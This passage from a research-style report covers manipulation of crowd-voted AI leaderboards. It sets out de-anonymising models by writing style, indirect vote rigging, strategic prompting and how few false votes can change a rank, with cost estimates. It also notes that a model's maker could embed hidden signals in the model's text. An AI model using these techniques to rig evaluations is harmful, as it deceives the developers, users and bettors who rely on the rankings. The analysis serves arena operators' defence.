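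Amazon had more success against the recruiters than against the reviews. Oak and Shafiq followed about 1,600 products whose sellers were seeking paid reviews, and nearly half lost no reviews over six weeks. In July 2022 Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups, including 147 of the 156 that the researchers were watching. By February 2023, 142 of the 147 had disappeared, and activity in the remaining groups had fallen sharply. Some of the trade probably moved to other services, since 26 agents said they kept backup channels there.

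Paid installs fall between this and professional fraud work. The installers are mostly real people using their own phones, but many do it regularly. *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (Farooqi, Feal and colleagues, 2020) studied platforms that pass developers' offers to "reward" apps, whose users earn cash or gift cards for completing tasks. The researchers published a simple voice-memo app, ordered 500 installs from each of three platforms, and received 1,679 in total. Two of the platforms delivered within two hours. Google's public install counter for the app rose from zero to over 1,000.

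Few of the installers wanted the app, and only seven used its recording button a day later. Between 42% and 98% of the installers, depending on the platform, had at least one other app with a word such as "money", "reward" or "cash" in its name.

The researchers then monitored seven platforms for three months in 2019 and collected 2,126 offers for 922 apps. Users earned an average of $0.06 for installing and opening an app, $0.34 for registering an account, $0.50 for tasks such as reaching a certain level in a game, and $2.98 for making a purchase. Developers paid more, because the platform and the reward app each took a share.

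Only some platforms vetted the developers who used them. During the campaigns, the public install count rose for 12% of apps on the platforms that vetted developers, 16% of apps on those that didn't, and 2% of 300 comparison apps. On the platforms that vetted developers, 7.5% of apps that weren't already in Google's top charts entered them, compared with 3.1% of the comparison apps. Apps on the other platforms were no more likely to enter the charts than the comparison apps. Those platforms mostly sold installs alone, while Google's charts also factor in how much people use an app.

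These are correlations, and developers who pay for installs may well advertise in other ways. Google also shows install counts in steps, such as 500 and then 1,000. A small app crosses a step more easily than one with millions of users, and the apps on the unvetted platforms were mostly small. That could explain part of their apparent gain.

Google seems to have removed few installs. The public install count fell for 2% of apps on the unvetted platforms and for none on the vetted ones. The count moves in steps, so removals too small to lower it by a step would not have shown.

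Some developers may not have known about the campaigns. Farooqi and colleagues wrote to the developers of 136 popular apps, and the three who replied said they hadn't known about the campaigns. One of them had hired outside marketing firms to find genuine users.

### Scripts and AI-written reviews

This evidence shows little use of scripts. Of the 18 men Rahman and colleagues interviewed, only one offered to post reviews by bot, and only if the client didn't object. Three used scripts to keep their accounts active but posted the reviews by hand. Of the 1,679 installs Farooqi and colleagues bought, four ran on software imitating a phone and seven came from cloud-computing services. Another 18 came from phones that had altered system software and shared a Wi-Fi network. One person probably controlled all of these phones in a single room.

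Language models have since made the text of a review almost free. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked people to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better. The researchers conclude that review systems need trustworthy proof of purchase, but the refunded purchases on Amazon would also pass that test.

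In the follow-up survey by Oak and Shafiq in January 2023, 14 agents said they already used ChatGPT, in some cases to write reviews for customers to post. Fortune (2024) reported that DoubleVerify, which sells advertising-fraud detection, had found tens of thousands of AI-written reviews supporting thousands of malicious apps. MediaPost's *AI-Generated Fake Reviews Found Across App Stores* reported that the company judged half of the reviews of one streaming app to be fake. DoubleVerify's findings don't show what share of all app reviews AI now writes.

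The most recent study suggests that AI may also change the kind of fake reviews people buy. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) found that as AI became cheaper and better, negative reviews increased on the platform it examined, but self-promotion did not. The researchers think firms were probably using AI to attack competitors. That would differ from the fraud Rahman and colleagues recorded, in which 95.5% of reviews gave four or five stars and only two of the 18 men had ever worked on a negative campaign.

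AI can write the reviews, but a fraudster still needs an account that the store accepts, and the cost of that account depends on the store's checks.

### What survives in the stores

Fake reviews are easier to recognise from the reviewer's history than from the text. Martens and Maalej gathered 60,431 fake reviews, nearly all from screenshots that reviewers had uploaded to one exchange as proof. They could match only 8,607 to reviews still in Apple's store, and compared those with 62.6 million other reviews. Their results therefore describe fakes that Apple had missed, and most of these came from a few sellers.

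The 721 people behind these reviews had written an average of 29.9 reviews each, compared with 2.5 for all reviewers. They posted about four times as often, and their accounts had been active for nearly twice as long. Apple had let some of them continue for years.

Five-star ratings were about as common among the fakes as among the other reviews (70% against 65%), but one-star ratings were much rarer (0.6% against 10%). The fakes were also longer, with a median of 111 characters against 63. On Google Play, however, Rahman and colleagues found that 63% of the fake reviews had ten words or fewer. The exchanges required a sentence or two, while some of the Google Play workers thought long reviews looked paid for. A filter based on length would therefore catch only some sellers' reviews.

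Martens and Maalej then trained a program to detect fakes from the reviewer's record, the app's ratings and the review's length, but not its text. It caught 91% of the known fakes in a test where one review in ten was fake. An arena could use similar records if its voters logged in, but it has much less data on voters who don't.

Fake reviews may raise an app's ranking before the store removes them. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026) examined 58 million reviews of 40,570 apps in Apple's Chinese store from 2018 and 2019. Apple eventually removed about a tenth of the reviews, and the researchers classified 86% of those as manipulated. Doubling an app's manipulated five-star reviews was associated with a rise of 82 places in the rankings within a week. The effect turned negative after about a month as Apple removed the reviews, but the full correction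 could take six months.

Fake one-star reviews were also associated with a rise in rank, of 68 places. Gu and colleagues suggest that shoppers recognised many of these reviews as fake, but that the extra reviews still made the app more visible. Arena votes cannot backfire in this way, because every vote for one model counts against the model it is compared with.

### Predictions for arenas

Each prediction below is labeled "Data" or "Analogy". "Data" predictions are based on observations of an arena, an arena's scoring formula or published betting rules. "Analogy" predictions assume that buyers and sellers of votes would behave like buyers and sellers of fake reviews.

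1. Where an arena accepts votes without an account, scripts will be the cheapest supply. (Data.) Zhao and colleagues' automated votes got through in 2024, although Arena has changed its checks since then.

2. As an arena tightens its checks, supply will shift from scripts to fraud workers and then to real people. (Analogy.) Sellers of app reviews already rely on people, and many recruit real users to look authentic. But no study here followed the same sellers before and after a store introduced a new check, so the order is an inference.

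3. A bought vote will cost less than a bought review. (Analogy.) It needs no installation and no published opinion. If a vote cost somewhere between the $0.06 reward for opening an app and the $0.83 price of a Google Play rating, 1,000 votes would cost $60 to $830. That excludes the time spent waiting for the right model to appear and working out which answer it wrote.

4. Sellers will spread votes over weeks when the buyer can wait. (Analogy.) A bettor who needs a lead at a fixed hour has more reason to buy a burst just before it.

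5. Votes against a rival will be more effective than fake one-star reviews. (Data.) This follows from the scoring formula, but it doesn't show that anyone will buy such votes, and few of the app-store workers had taken negative jobs.

6. Bought voters will distort the scores of models that nobody paid them to help or harm. (Analogy.) Like the Amazon reviewers who panned good products, they will need other votes to make their records look normal, and may not bother to judge those answers honestly.

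7. The wording of prompts will rarely expose bought votes. (Analogy.) AI can write varied and plausible prompts as cheaply as reviews, but Meng and colleagues did not test prompts.

8. Some laboratories will benefit from votes they did not knowingly buy. (Analogy.) A marketing firm that has promised a better rank could order them without telling its client, as may have happened with paid installs.

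9. Deleting false votes will come too late to stop some buyers from profiting. (Data for bettors, analogy for laboratories.) Kalshi ignores changes to the leaderboard after a contract expires. A laboratory could likewise keep the press coverage from a rank that it held for a few weeks.

10. Watching the places where sellers recruit voters will expose some campaigns that vote records miss. (Analogy.) Amazon found thousands of review groups this way, but a trade with so few possible customers might never need to advertise in public.

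## Whether hidden model names and random pairing protect an arena

A developer who buys ratings for an app tells the reviewers which app to rate. A buyer of arena votes has less control, because the voters have to wait for the right model and then recognise its answer.

### Waiting for the right model

If an arena draws evenly from K models, each model appears in 2/K of the battles. The Chatbot Arena records behind the largest simulations cover 129 models, so each would appear in 1.55% of battles. A voter would meet a particular model about once in 65 interactions, counting every prompt whether or not a vote follows. This hardly matters to honest visitors, who can judge any pair, but someone trying to manipulate one model's ranking needs many more interactions than votes. In one simulated attack in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, casting 381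 useful votes took 24,000 interactions.

The wait for a given model depends on how many models the arena still shows. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) puts the number on the live site at about 300, which would make the wait 150 interactions. But some listed models may hardly ever appear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models. If the site had drawn the other 38 evenly, each would have appeared in one battle in 19. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired from battles.

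Arenas also show some models far more often than others. Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and calculated, for each company, the highest share of a day's battles that any one of its models appeared in. The table also includes the two Yi-Lightning models that Zhao and colleagues repeatedly encountered just before the models were released. The two appeared equally often, so each was in about a fifth of the battles.

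| Model | Share of battles | Interactions per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 129 models drawn evenly | 1.6% | 65 |
| Reka (a small start-up), peak day | 3.3% | 30 |
| Meta, peak day | 17.9% | 6 |
| Either Yi-Lightning model, October 2024 | about 20% | 5 |
| xAI, peak day | 22.0% | 5 |
| Google and OpenAI, peak day | 34% | 3 |

The daily peaks are rough estimates because the sample averages only about 65 battles a day, and picking each company's highest day exaggerates its usual rate. Even so, a model that appears in a fifth of all battles comes up 13 times as often as it would if all models were sampled equally.

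Extra sampling reduces a cheat's work, but it doesn't increase the cheat's share of the votes, because honest voters see the model more often too. To supply 100 of a new model's first 1,000 votes, a cheat needs 500 interactions if the model appears in a fifth of battles, and about 6,450 under even sampling. If every battle ended in a vote, the cheat would need a tenth of the site's traffic in both cases, but extra sampling would shorten the time to a thirteenth.

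Arena's April 2026 policy said it might show some models more often, such as new and leading ones. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version online in October 2026, drops these examples and mentions only "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". It is unclear from the new wording whether the practice has changed. In both versions, Arena says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. This is true if the votes are honest, but reweighting doesn't remove false votes.

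### Recognising the model

The easiest way to identify a model is to ask its name, but Arena discards votes from conversations where the answer reveals the model. Researchers have therefore tested whether style alone is enough to identify a model.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* covers 22 models. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt and trained a simple program to separate one model's answers from the rest by counting words. With the most revealing prompts, the program was right more than 95% of the time for most of the models, compared with 50% for guessing. Models were easiest to identify on prompts involving mathematics, code or languages other than English. Using only the number of words in an answer still gave 67% to 78% accuracy on English prompts.

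That program had an advantage, since it had already seen other answers to the same prompt. Cho and Kim (2026) set a harder test in *InterPol*, using newer models and prompts from Arena's users. A program was given two answers, one from the target model, and had to pick the target's. A program using word counts was right 71% of the time for GPT-4o, 85% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small language model trained for the task was right 91%, 95% and 100% of the time. Word counts have become less reliable, but the newer models still have recognisable styles.

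Fleisig and colleagues found that answers from open-weight models, which anyone can download, were much easier to identify than answers from proprietary ones. For each of ten models, they took 200 answers from Arena's public data, a quarter of them written by that model. Precision, the share of answers attributed to a model that it had written, was above 80% for six of the seven open-weight models and slightly lower for the seventh. It was 40% to 50% for the three OpenAI models, compared with 25% for guessing.

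Open-weight models are easier to identify because anyone can run them and calculate how likely they were to produce a given answer. For the OpenAI models, the researchers only compared each answer with one new answer to the same prompt. Cho and Kim's 91% for GPT-4o suggests that the lower figures come largely from this crude comparison, so an operator shouldn't rely on proprietary models staying anonymous.

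All these tests made the target much more common than it would be in an arena with even sampling. Suppose a program recognises 95% of the target's answers but also mistakes 5% of other models' answers for the target's. In 1,000 battles among 129 evenly sampled models, it would correctly identify about 15 of the target's 16 or so answers and wrongly pick about 99 of the other 1,984. Only 13% of the answers it picked would be the target's.

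Errors of this size are realistic. Zhao and colleagues recognised at least 91% of the answers from three open-weight models but mistook 10% to 13% of other models' answers for theirs. Such mistakes waste some of the cheat's votes and add noise to other models' scores, but they do the target little harm because the votes are spread over many models. A stricter program would make fewer false matches but miss more of the target's answers.

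However, if the target appears in a fifth of battles, the same 95%-accurate program is correct for 68% of the answers it picks. Random pairing and hidden names reinforce each other for an established model, but both protections weaken when the arena shows a new model more often.

Hidden names offer almost no protection against a model's own maker. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out that a company that serves its model through an API could compare the answers in an arena with its own records. The company could also build a hidden signal into the model's text. Hidden names do more to hinder fans, investors, bettors and companies that want to vote against a rival.

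Hidden names give image arenas less protection. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 280 prompts from the image arena run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Visitors to that arena vote on pictures made from ready-made prompts. The researchers generated 30 pictures per prompt with each of 22 models, then matched each new picture to the model whose pictures it most resembled. They named the right model 91% of the time, compared with less than 5% for random guessing.

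The method worked because one model's pictures for a prompt resemble each other more than they resemble another model's. Programs trained in advance on other prompts did much worse, at 55% or below. Taking the choice of prompt away from voters does not make image models anonymous, though matching a single prompt against all 22 models takes 660 pictures.

### Votes between other models

With indirect voting, a cheat who wants to lift model A also votes in battles between other models, such as B and C, instead of just waiting for A to appear. A false vote for B raises B's score and lowers C's. A's score depends on its record against both. If A has won half its battles against B, the rise in B's score raises A's too, but the fall in C's score lowers it.

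To a first approximation, A's score changes by a weighted average of the changes in its opponents' scores:

Δθₐ = Σ wⱼΔθⱼ / Σ wⱼ, with wⱼ = nⱼpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of battles between A and opponent j, and pⱼ is the fitted probability that A wins one of them. The formula follows from the rule that a model's expected wins must equal its actual wins. Opponents have the most influence when A has met them often and they are close to it in strength.

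Suppose A has had 300 battles against B and 100 against C, and all three are evenly matched. If a batch of false votes raises B by 4 points and lowers C by 4, A rises by 2 points. A therefore gains 6 points relative to C, which may be enough to overtake it.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this method, which they call omnipresent rigging, on about 1.7 million past votes. The table shows the average gain for six models that started around 92nd place out of 129. In the direct version, the cheat votes only when the target appears. The second column is calculated by assuming that models are sampled evenly.

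| New interactions | Battles that include the target | Places gained by direct voting | Places gained with indirect voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 78 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 155 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 310 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 775 | 13 | 22 |

Direct voting did no better when the cheat also cast ties or random votes in the remaining battles. All the direct versions together gained an average of 4 places for 20,000 interactions, compared with about 10 for indirect voting.

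Each direct vote still has far more effect. About 310 direct votes gained 5 places, or 62 votes per place, while indirect voting used 2,000 votes per place. Indirect voting does better in this simulation only because the cheat no longer has to skip 98% of battles. It also leaves the operator about 65 times as many false votes to examine.

These results assume that the cheat knows every model's name, that the arena samples models evenly and that nobody else is voting. Min and colleagues relaxed these assumptions one at a time, again with 20,000 interactions. When the target never appeared, direct voting gained nothing, but indirect voting still gained 5 or 6 places, depending on the version. When the cheat couldn't identify the models in half of the battles, indirect voting gained 4 to 6 places and direct voting at most 3. Adding 100,000 honest votes made little difference.

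The starting position mattered much more. Indirect voting raised 22 other models, most of them higher in the table, by only about 2 places on average, compared with 1 for direct voting. The results also varied widely between models, and between versions of indirect voting on the same model. One version moved an older GPT-4 model from 12th to 5th, while another left its rank unchanged.

Min and colleagues say in their abstract that "only hundreds of new votes" can improve a model's rank. The smallest number of new votes in their detailed results for the 1.7 million votes is 5,000, which gained 5 places. A few hundred might therefore move a model past one close neighbour in the lower half of the table, but not up ten places.

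"Hundreds" better fits the smaller simulation, which had 25 models and about 23,000 votes. Adding 500 votes there would be about 2% of the total, and the same share of 1.7 million votes is about 37,000. "Hundreds" is a reasonable warning for the operator of a small or new arena, but a poor estimate for Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes.

The smaller simulation was also more realistic, because the cheat had to identify the models from their answers. Indirect voting raised the target by an average of 3 to 5 places, compared with fewer than 2 for direct voting, even though the direct voter always recognised the target. Adjusting the scores for the length of answers didn't prevent the gains. Min and colleagues also tried their identification program on 360 answers that three models gave on the live site, and it picked the right model from 25 candidates for 328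 of them.

In Cho and Kim's simulations, their detector reduced the interactions an attack needed by 19% compared with earlier identification methods. Voting against competitors as well as for the target reduced them by about 70%. Simple identification was already good enough for most of the attack, so the greater obstacle was waiting for the target to appear.

Indirect voting exploits a weakness that elections had long before AI models. Fleisig and colleagues trace it to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. A voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival below candidates the voter likes less. The Bradley-Terry model in effect ranks AI models the same way. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found effective strategic voting in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections. In their simulation, with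 55 models and about 100,000 votes, up to 10,000 false votes lifted one model by 20 places and 23 models by more than ten.

### Honest votes on chosen questions

In strategic prompting, the cheat asks the kind of question that the favoured model answers well, and then votes honestly. The cheat does not need to wait for that model to appear or to identify it. The votes still distort the ranking because the questions no longer represent what people ordinarily ask.

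In a test, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 copies of real battles in that language. The largest gain was 15 places. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. Adding as few as 500 battles changed some models' ranks.

Luck probably explains part of these gains. The researchers accepted any language with at least 20 battles, so the simulation could have repeated a single real vote hundreds of times. Choosing a model's best result from about 40 languages also favours languages in which it happened to win a few close battles. Models tended to gain more when their best language had few battles. New votes from real Hungarian speakers might put Reka Core lower than the copied votes did.

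A second test is more convincing. Fleisig and colleagues divided prompts by whether they involved complexity, creativity, specialist knowledge or mathematics, and the largest gain was still 14 places. These groups are broader than Hungarian or Croatian, so a few chance votes are less likely to explain the result. In both tests, though, the added battles could equal a tenth of the whole dataset. Adding that many is much easier on one of Arena's smaller leaderboards than on the text leaderboard.

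An operator might notice a sudden wave of Hungarian prompts, but extra mathematics questions would attract less attention. Honest users can cause the same distortion unintentionally, for example if a model becomes popular in one country and its users start voting in an arena in large numbers. Arena's ban on "bad-faith votes" may not cover strategic prompting, since each voter really prefers the answer they vote for.

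A laboratory could combine strategic prompting with control over which models enter the arena. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding ten copies of another model, chosen because it often beat the target's rivals but lost to the target. The combination lifted one model by 45 places, although only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten places. Random pairing doesn't prevent this, because the added copies change the opponents every other model faces.

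### What blind pairing is worth beside an open target

Blind pairing is most useful against ordinary people paid for a single rating or vote, whose reviews app stores find especially hard to tell from honest ones. A developer who pays 1,000 real users to rate an app once each gets 1,000 ratings. If 1,000 real users each vote in one arena battle, about 16 of them meet the buyer's model when the arena draws 129 models evenly, or about 200 when the model appears in a fifth of battles. Most of the voters would also need software to recognise it.

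How often a model appears in battles can greatly change the price of a useful vote. Suppose a buyer pays $0.06 per interaction, the average reward app users received for installing and opening an app. If the arena samples models evenly, each useful vote costs about $3.90, compared with the average of $2.16 that fraud workers charged for a Google Play review. If the model appears in a fifth of battles, the cost falls to $0.30. Someone running a script pays no wages, so the extra interactions cost little unless the arena limits them.

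This gives vote buyers a stronger reason than app developers have to use scripts, or workers who submit thousands of prompts each. Strategic prompting is the exception, because one-off recruits can ask a question in the chosen language or subject and vote as they please without recognising any model. The buyer would need a great many of these recruits.

The protection is weakest around a launch, when a model's maker may have the most to gain. An arena could strengthen it by limiting how often a new model appears. If the limit were 5% of battles instead of 20%, a cheat would need an average of 20 interactions to meet the model instead of 5. But the ranking would be slower, because collecting the model's first 1,000 votes would take 20,000 battles that end in a vote, instead of 5,000.

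## How many false votes it takes to change a rank

Once a cheat has found the right battle, the effect of a false vote depends mainly on how many real votes the model already has. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a simple estimate of this effect, and simulations on past votes provide a rough check.

### What one false win does

Suppose a model has fought N battles and won a share p of them, counting a tie as half a win. It has Np wins and N(1 − p) losses. A cheater then adds k battles that the model wins.

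To keep the sum simple, treat the opponents as equally strong and hold their scores fixed. The fit then sets the model's lead over them to the logarithm of its wins divided by its losses. The false votes leave the losses alone and raise the wins from Np to Np + k, so the model's strength rises by

Δθ = ln((Np + k) / Np) = ln(1 + k/(Np)) ≈ k/(Np)

The last step is accurate when k is much smaller than Np. Multiplying the result by 173.7 converts it to rating points, so a model gains about 1.7 points for every 1% that false votes add to its wins.

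A model with 20,071 votes that wins 60% of its battles has about 12,000 wins, so 696 false wins would increase its win count by 5.8% and raise its score by about 10 points.

For false losses, N(1 − p) replaces Np. The same model has about 8,000 losses, so each false loss moves its score 1.5 times as far as a false win. By this estimate, lowering a strong model's score takes fewer false votes than raising it by the same amount.

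A false win raises a model's score more against a stronger opponent. The effect is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the rating formula's predicted chance that the model wins that battle. A false win over an equal opponent therefore has five times the effect of one over an opponent the model should beat 90% of the time.

### Simulated attacks on past votes

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested attacks by adding false votes to 1.67 million real ones. The simulated attacker recognised the target model with 95% accuracy and voted only when that model seemed to be present. The researchers recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions.

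| Target | Real votes | Change of rank | False votes | Share of its real votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 14,514 | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 3.8% | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 3.5% | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 77,509 | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 2.2% | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 4th | 322 | 0.7% | 18,000 |
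| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 3rd | 2,367 | 5.0% | 144,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 6.6% | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 128th | 126 | 5.2% | 10,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 15.6% | 24,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 53% | 85,000 |

The Gemini row matches the worked example, so the formula puts the gap between first and second at about 10 points. Pushing ChatGPT-4o-latest down to second closes the same gap, but it takes 557 false losses. At the same 60% win rate, the formula converts those losses to about 16 points, so at least one of the estimates is wrong. For the other three neighbouring pairs in the top five, the two estimates agree once and otherwise differ by a factor of about two or three. The formula gives the scale of an attack, but an operator should allow for it being off by a factor of two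 or three.

The number of places a model gains is a poor guide to how many false votes it needs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 322 votes to reach fourth place but 2,367 to reach third, because the rating gap between fourth and third was much wider. Fleisig and colleagues similarly found that the best predictor of how easily false votes could lift a model was the number of rivals within 50 points above it.

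LLaMA-13B climbed four places with 381 false votes, about an eighth of what Claude needed for the same climb. As a share of the model's own votes, though, that was more than twice what Claude needed. Models at the bottom take fewer false votes to move because few people have voted on them, but hardly anyone has a reason to pay to move them.

The short form k/(Np) is also inaccurate here. If LLaMA-13B won a fifth of its battles, it had about 490 wins. Adding 381 more would raise its score by 135 points under the short form, but by 100 under the full logarithm.

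Recognizing the target model more accurately would have only slightly reduced the number of votes a cheat needed. Raising LLaMA-13B by 50 places took 1,383 votes with 90% accuracy and 1,246 with perfect recognition, although the number of interactions fell from 100,000 to 80,000.

The published vote counts seem to leave out the cheat's mistakes. If all 129 models are equally likely to be drawn, Gemini should appear in about 698 of 45,000 battles, which is close to the 696 votes reported. If the cheat also mistook another model for Gemini in 5% of the remaining battles, it would cast about 2,200 more votes. The 477,322 users in the records had cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so 696 votes are about as many as 200 average users would cast. Including the mistaken votes raises that to more than 800 users.

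### The same number of ratings in an app store

About 700 bought ratings would have a much less visible effect on an established app. If the app has 20,000 ratings averaging 4.2 stars, 700 five-star ratings would raise the average to 4.23. A store that shows one decimal place would still display 4.2. The developer would need about 1,300 five-star ratings for the store to display 4.3.

The difference comes partly from what each system publishes. An arena ranks its models even when the gaps are tiny, so a 10-point shift can change which one ranks first. An app's average rating also can't exceed five stars, while a Bradley-Terry score has no upper limit. One-star ratings can move the app's average further. 700 of them would lower it to 4.09, a shift four times as large as the same number of five-star ratings would cause.

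This comparison favours the stores, because many apps have far fewer ratings. New apps in Rahman and colleagues' sample had an average of 33 reviews. For an app with that many, another 33 five-star reviews would raise the rating from 4.2 to 4.6.

### What a tenth of the votes can do

Zhao and colleagues took a public set of about 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes and replaced a percentage of the honest votes with votes for a chosen model. With 10% replaced, Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 21st to 17th, Mistral-7b-instruct from 36th to 29th, and Llama-2-13b-chat from 39th to 28th. The paper reports the last gain as nine places, but the ranks it lists are eleven apart.

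Ten per cent is a smaller campaign than it sounds, because the cheat can only help a model in battles where it appears. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, so a tenth of one model's battles averaged fewer than 200 votes. For a model that wins half its battles, replacing a tenth of the votes with wins adds about 35 points. Adding the same number of wins instead would give about 32, since the honest votes would remain.

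Some of the movement was probably due to chance. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of all votes with random ones, Llama-2-13b-chat rose five places and Mistral-7b-instruct fell five. When only 1% of votes were false votes in its favour, Llama-2-7b-chat dropped two places. The 10% results are good evidence that a model can move several places, but three models are too few to estimate how many places to expect.

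### When a handful of votes decides first place

Oyarhoseini and colleagues looked for the smallest set of changes that would change which model ranks first on a leaderboard. Their method estimates how much each possible vote would change the score gap between two models, picks the most influential votes, and refits the scores to check the result. In the same Chatbot Arena data, nine added votes out of 57,477 were enough. This worked even when the higher-rated model won every added battle, so none of the nine votes had to look suspicious.

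They also tested reversing and dropping votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, had already searched for the fewest votes whose removal would change the leader. The table shows how many changes it took to replace the leader in each search. Oyarhoseini and colleagues stopped searching at 5% of the data.

| Data | Votes or games | Added | Reversed | Dropped | Dropped (Huang and colleagues) |
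|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | none found | 25 | 50 | 28 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | none found | 12 | 179 | 18 |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | none found | 46 | 92 | 92 |
| US professional basketball | 109,892 | 55 | 15 | 24 | 17 |

The "Added" column is the relevant one for fraud, because a cheat can add votes but can't drop or reverse anyone else's. Dropping or reversing votes still shows how fragile a ranking is. The operator's filters drop votes all the time, and when two models are this close, a small change to a filter could decide which one comes first.

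The two votes that Huang and colleagues dropped were surprising defeats of the second-place model, GPT-4-1106-preview, by models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect on the fit. GPT-4-1106-preview had been in more battles than any other model in the data, but its rank still changed because the leader was so close.

A ranking can be this fragile even without careless voters. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team. MT-Bench's ranking was much harder to change, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it used expert voters and 80 carefully written questions. It also ranks only six models, so the gaps between them are probably wider.

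The three results of "none found" should not reassure an operator much. Reversing a defeat has the same effect as adding 1/(1 − q) wins in the same pairing, or two wins if the models are equal. Vision Arena's 25 reversals should therefore correspond to between 50 and a few hundred added votes, well within the limit of about 1,490. The search chose its votes from the original scores without refitting, so it may have kept adding votes to a pairing after they had lost most of their effect. It also had to drop 179 votes in WebDev Arena, where Huang and colleagues had to drop only 18, although the two teams may have handled ties differently. The MT-Bench result is more believable because both searches had to drop 92 votes there.

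Nine votes is an equally misleading measure of the effort an attack takes. The attacker would need the full voting record to choose those votes, and would then have to wait for the arena to show the right pairs of models. The 64 models in the data form 2,016 pairs. If all nine votes needed the same pair and the arena was equally likely to show any pair, the attacker would have to wait about 18,000 battles.

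Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a more realistic test in which pairs arrived one at a time and the cheat could vote or pass. Their method took an average of about 74 votes across the datasets to move a model into or out of a top group, such as the top ten. The indirect voting method of Min and colleagues took about 92. Both methods assume that the cheat knows every model's name, and each target model started right next to the group's boundary.

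### Leads larger than the margin of error

Because tiny leads are easy to reverse, a careful reader could ignore any lead when the two models' confidence intervals overlap. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested this stricter rule at one boundary in each dataset. Reversing the order and separating the intervals took on average 13 times as many changes as reversing the order alone. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in the Chatbot Arena data, the number of added votes needed rose from 2 to 26.

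To swap two models, a cheat only has to close the gap between them, g. To separate their intervals in the opposite order, the cheat must also build a new lead as large as the two margins of error together. The distance grows from g to g + m₁ + m₂. If the margins stay the same and each vote moves the scores equally far, the work grows by a factor of

(g + m₁ + m₂) / g

A factor of 13 means that the two models' margins add up to 12 times the gap between their scores, which can happen when the models are nearly tied. The factor is smaller when the models are further apart. In mid-November 2026, Arena listed the top two text models at 1526 ± 10 and 1522 ± 5. Swapping them requires a shift of 4 points. Reversing their order so that their intervals no longer overlap requires 19, which is larger by a factor of just under 5.

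The stricter rule would not stop bettors, though, because their contracts pay out on any lead.

### The estimate for a leaderboard of today's size

Fleisig and colleagues tested whether more data makes a leaderboard safer. They repeated their attacks on datasets from a quarter to twice the size of their original 100,000 votes, keeping false votes at about a tenth of the total. The largest gains in rank stayed about the same, so the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. They built the larger datasets by reusing existing battles, so the test did not include the new models that a growing arena would attract.

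In the original dataset, gains of two or three places took under 2% of the votes. Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on its text leaderboard on 22 November, and 2% of that is about 185,000. That figure applies to a cheater who votes in every battle, including those without the target model. If the cheater votes only for or against one model, the number of votes needed depends on how many that model already has. The 427 models average about 43,000 votes each, but the top-ranked model had only 4,273 in mid-November and one older model had 194,909.

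The next table applies the full formula to Arena's mid-November scores, assuming that every model wins 60% of its battles. The first row is a hypothetical model that has just reached the 1,000 votes Arena requires for a listing.

| Model's position | Real votes | Change in score | Result | False votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly listed | 1,000 | +10 | depends on its neighbours | 36 |
| 1st | 4,273 | −4 | level with 2nd | 40 |
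| 2nd | 20,779 | +4 | level with 1st | 290 |
| 3rd | 12,696 | +15 | level with 1st | 690 |
| 5th | 45,469 | +22 | level with 1st | 3,700 |
| 21st | 132,181 | +10 | about 10th | 4,700 |
| 76th | 35,094 | +5 | about 64th | 610 |

Voting against the current leader changes the top rank with the fewest votes, because the leader is the newest of the leading models. Even if the true number is 120, three times the estimate of 40, it is a tiny part of the 9.2 million votes. The 76th-ranked model could gain a dozen places with about 600 votes because so many rivals have almost the same score.

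Arena's published margins give a partial check on these figures. Under the same assumptions, a 95% margin of error should be about

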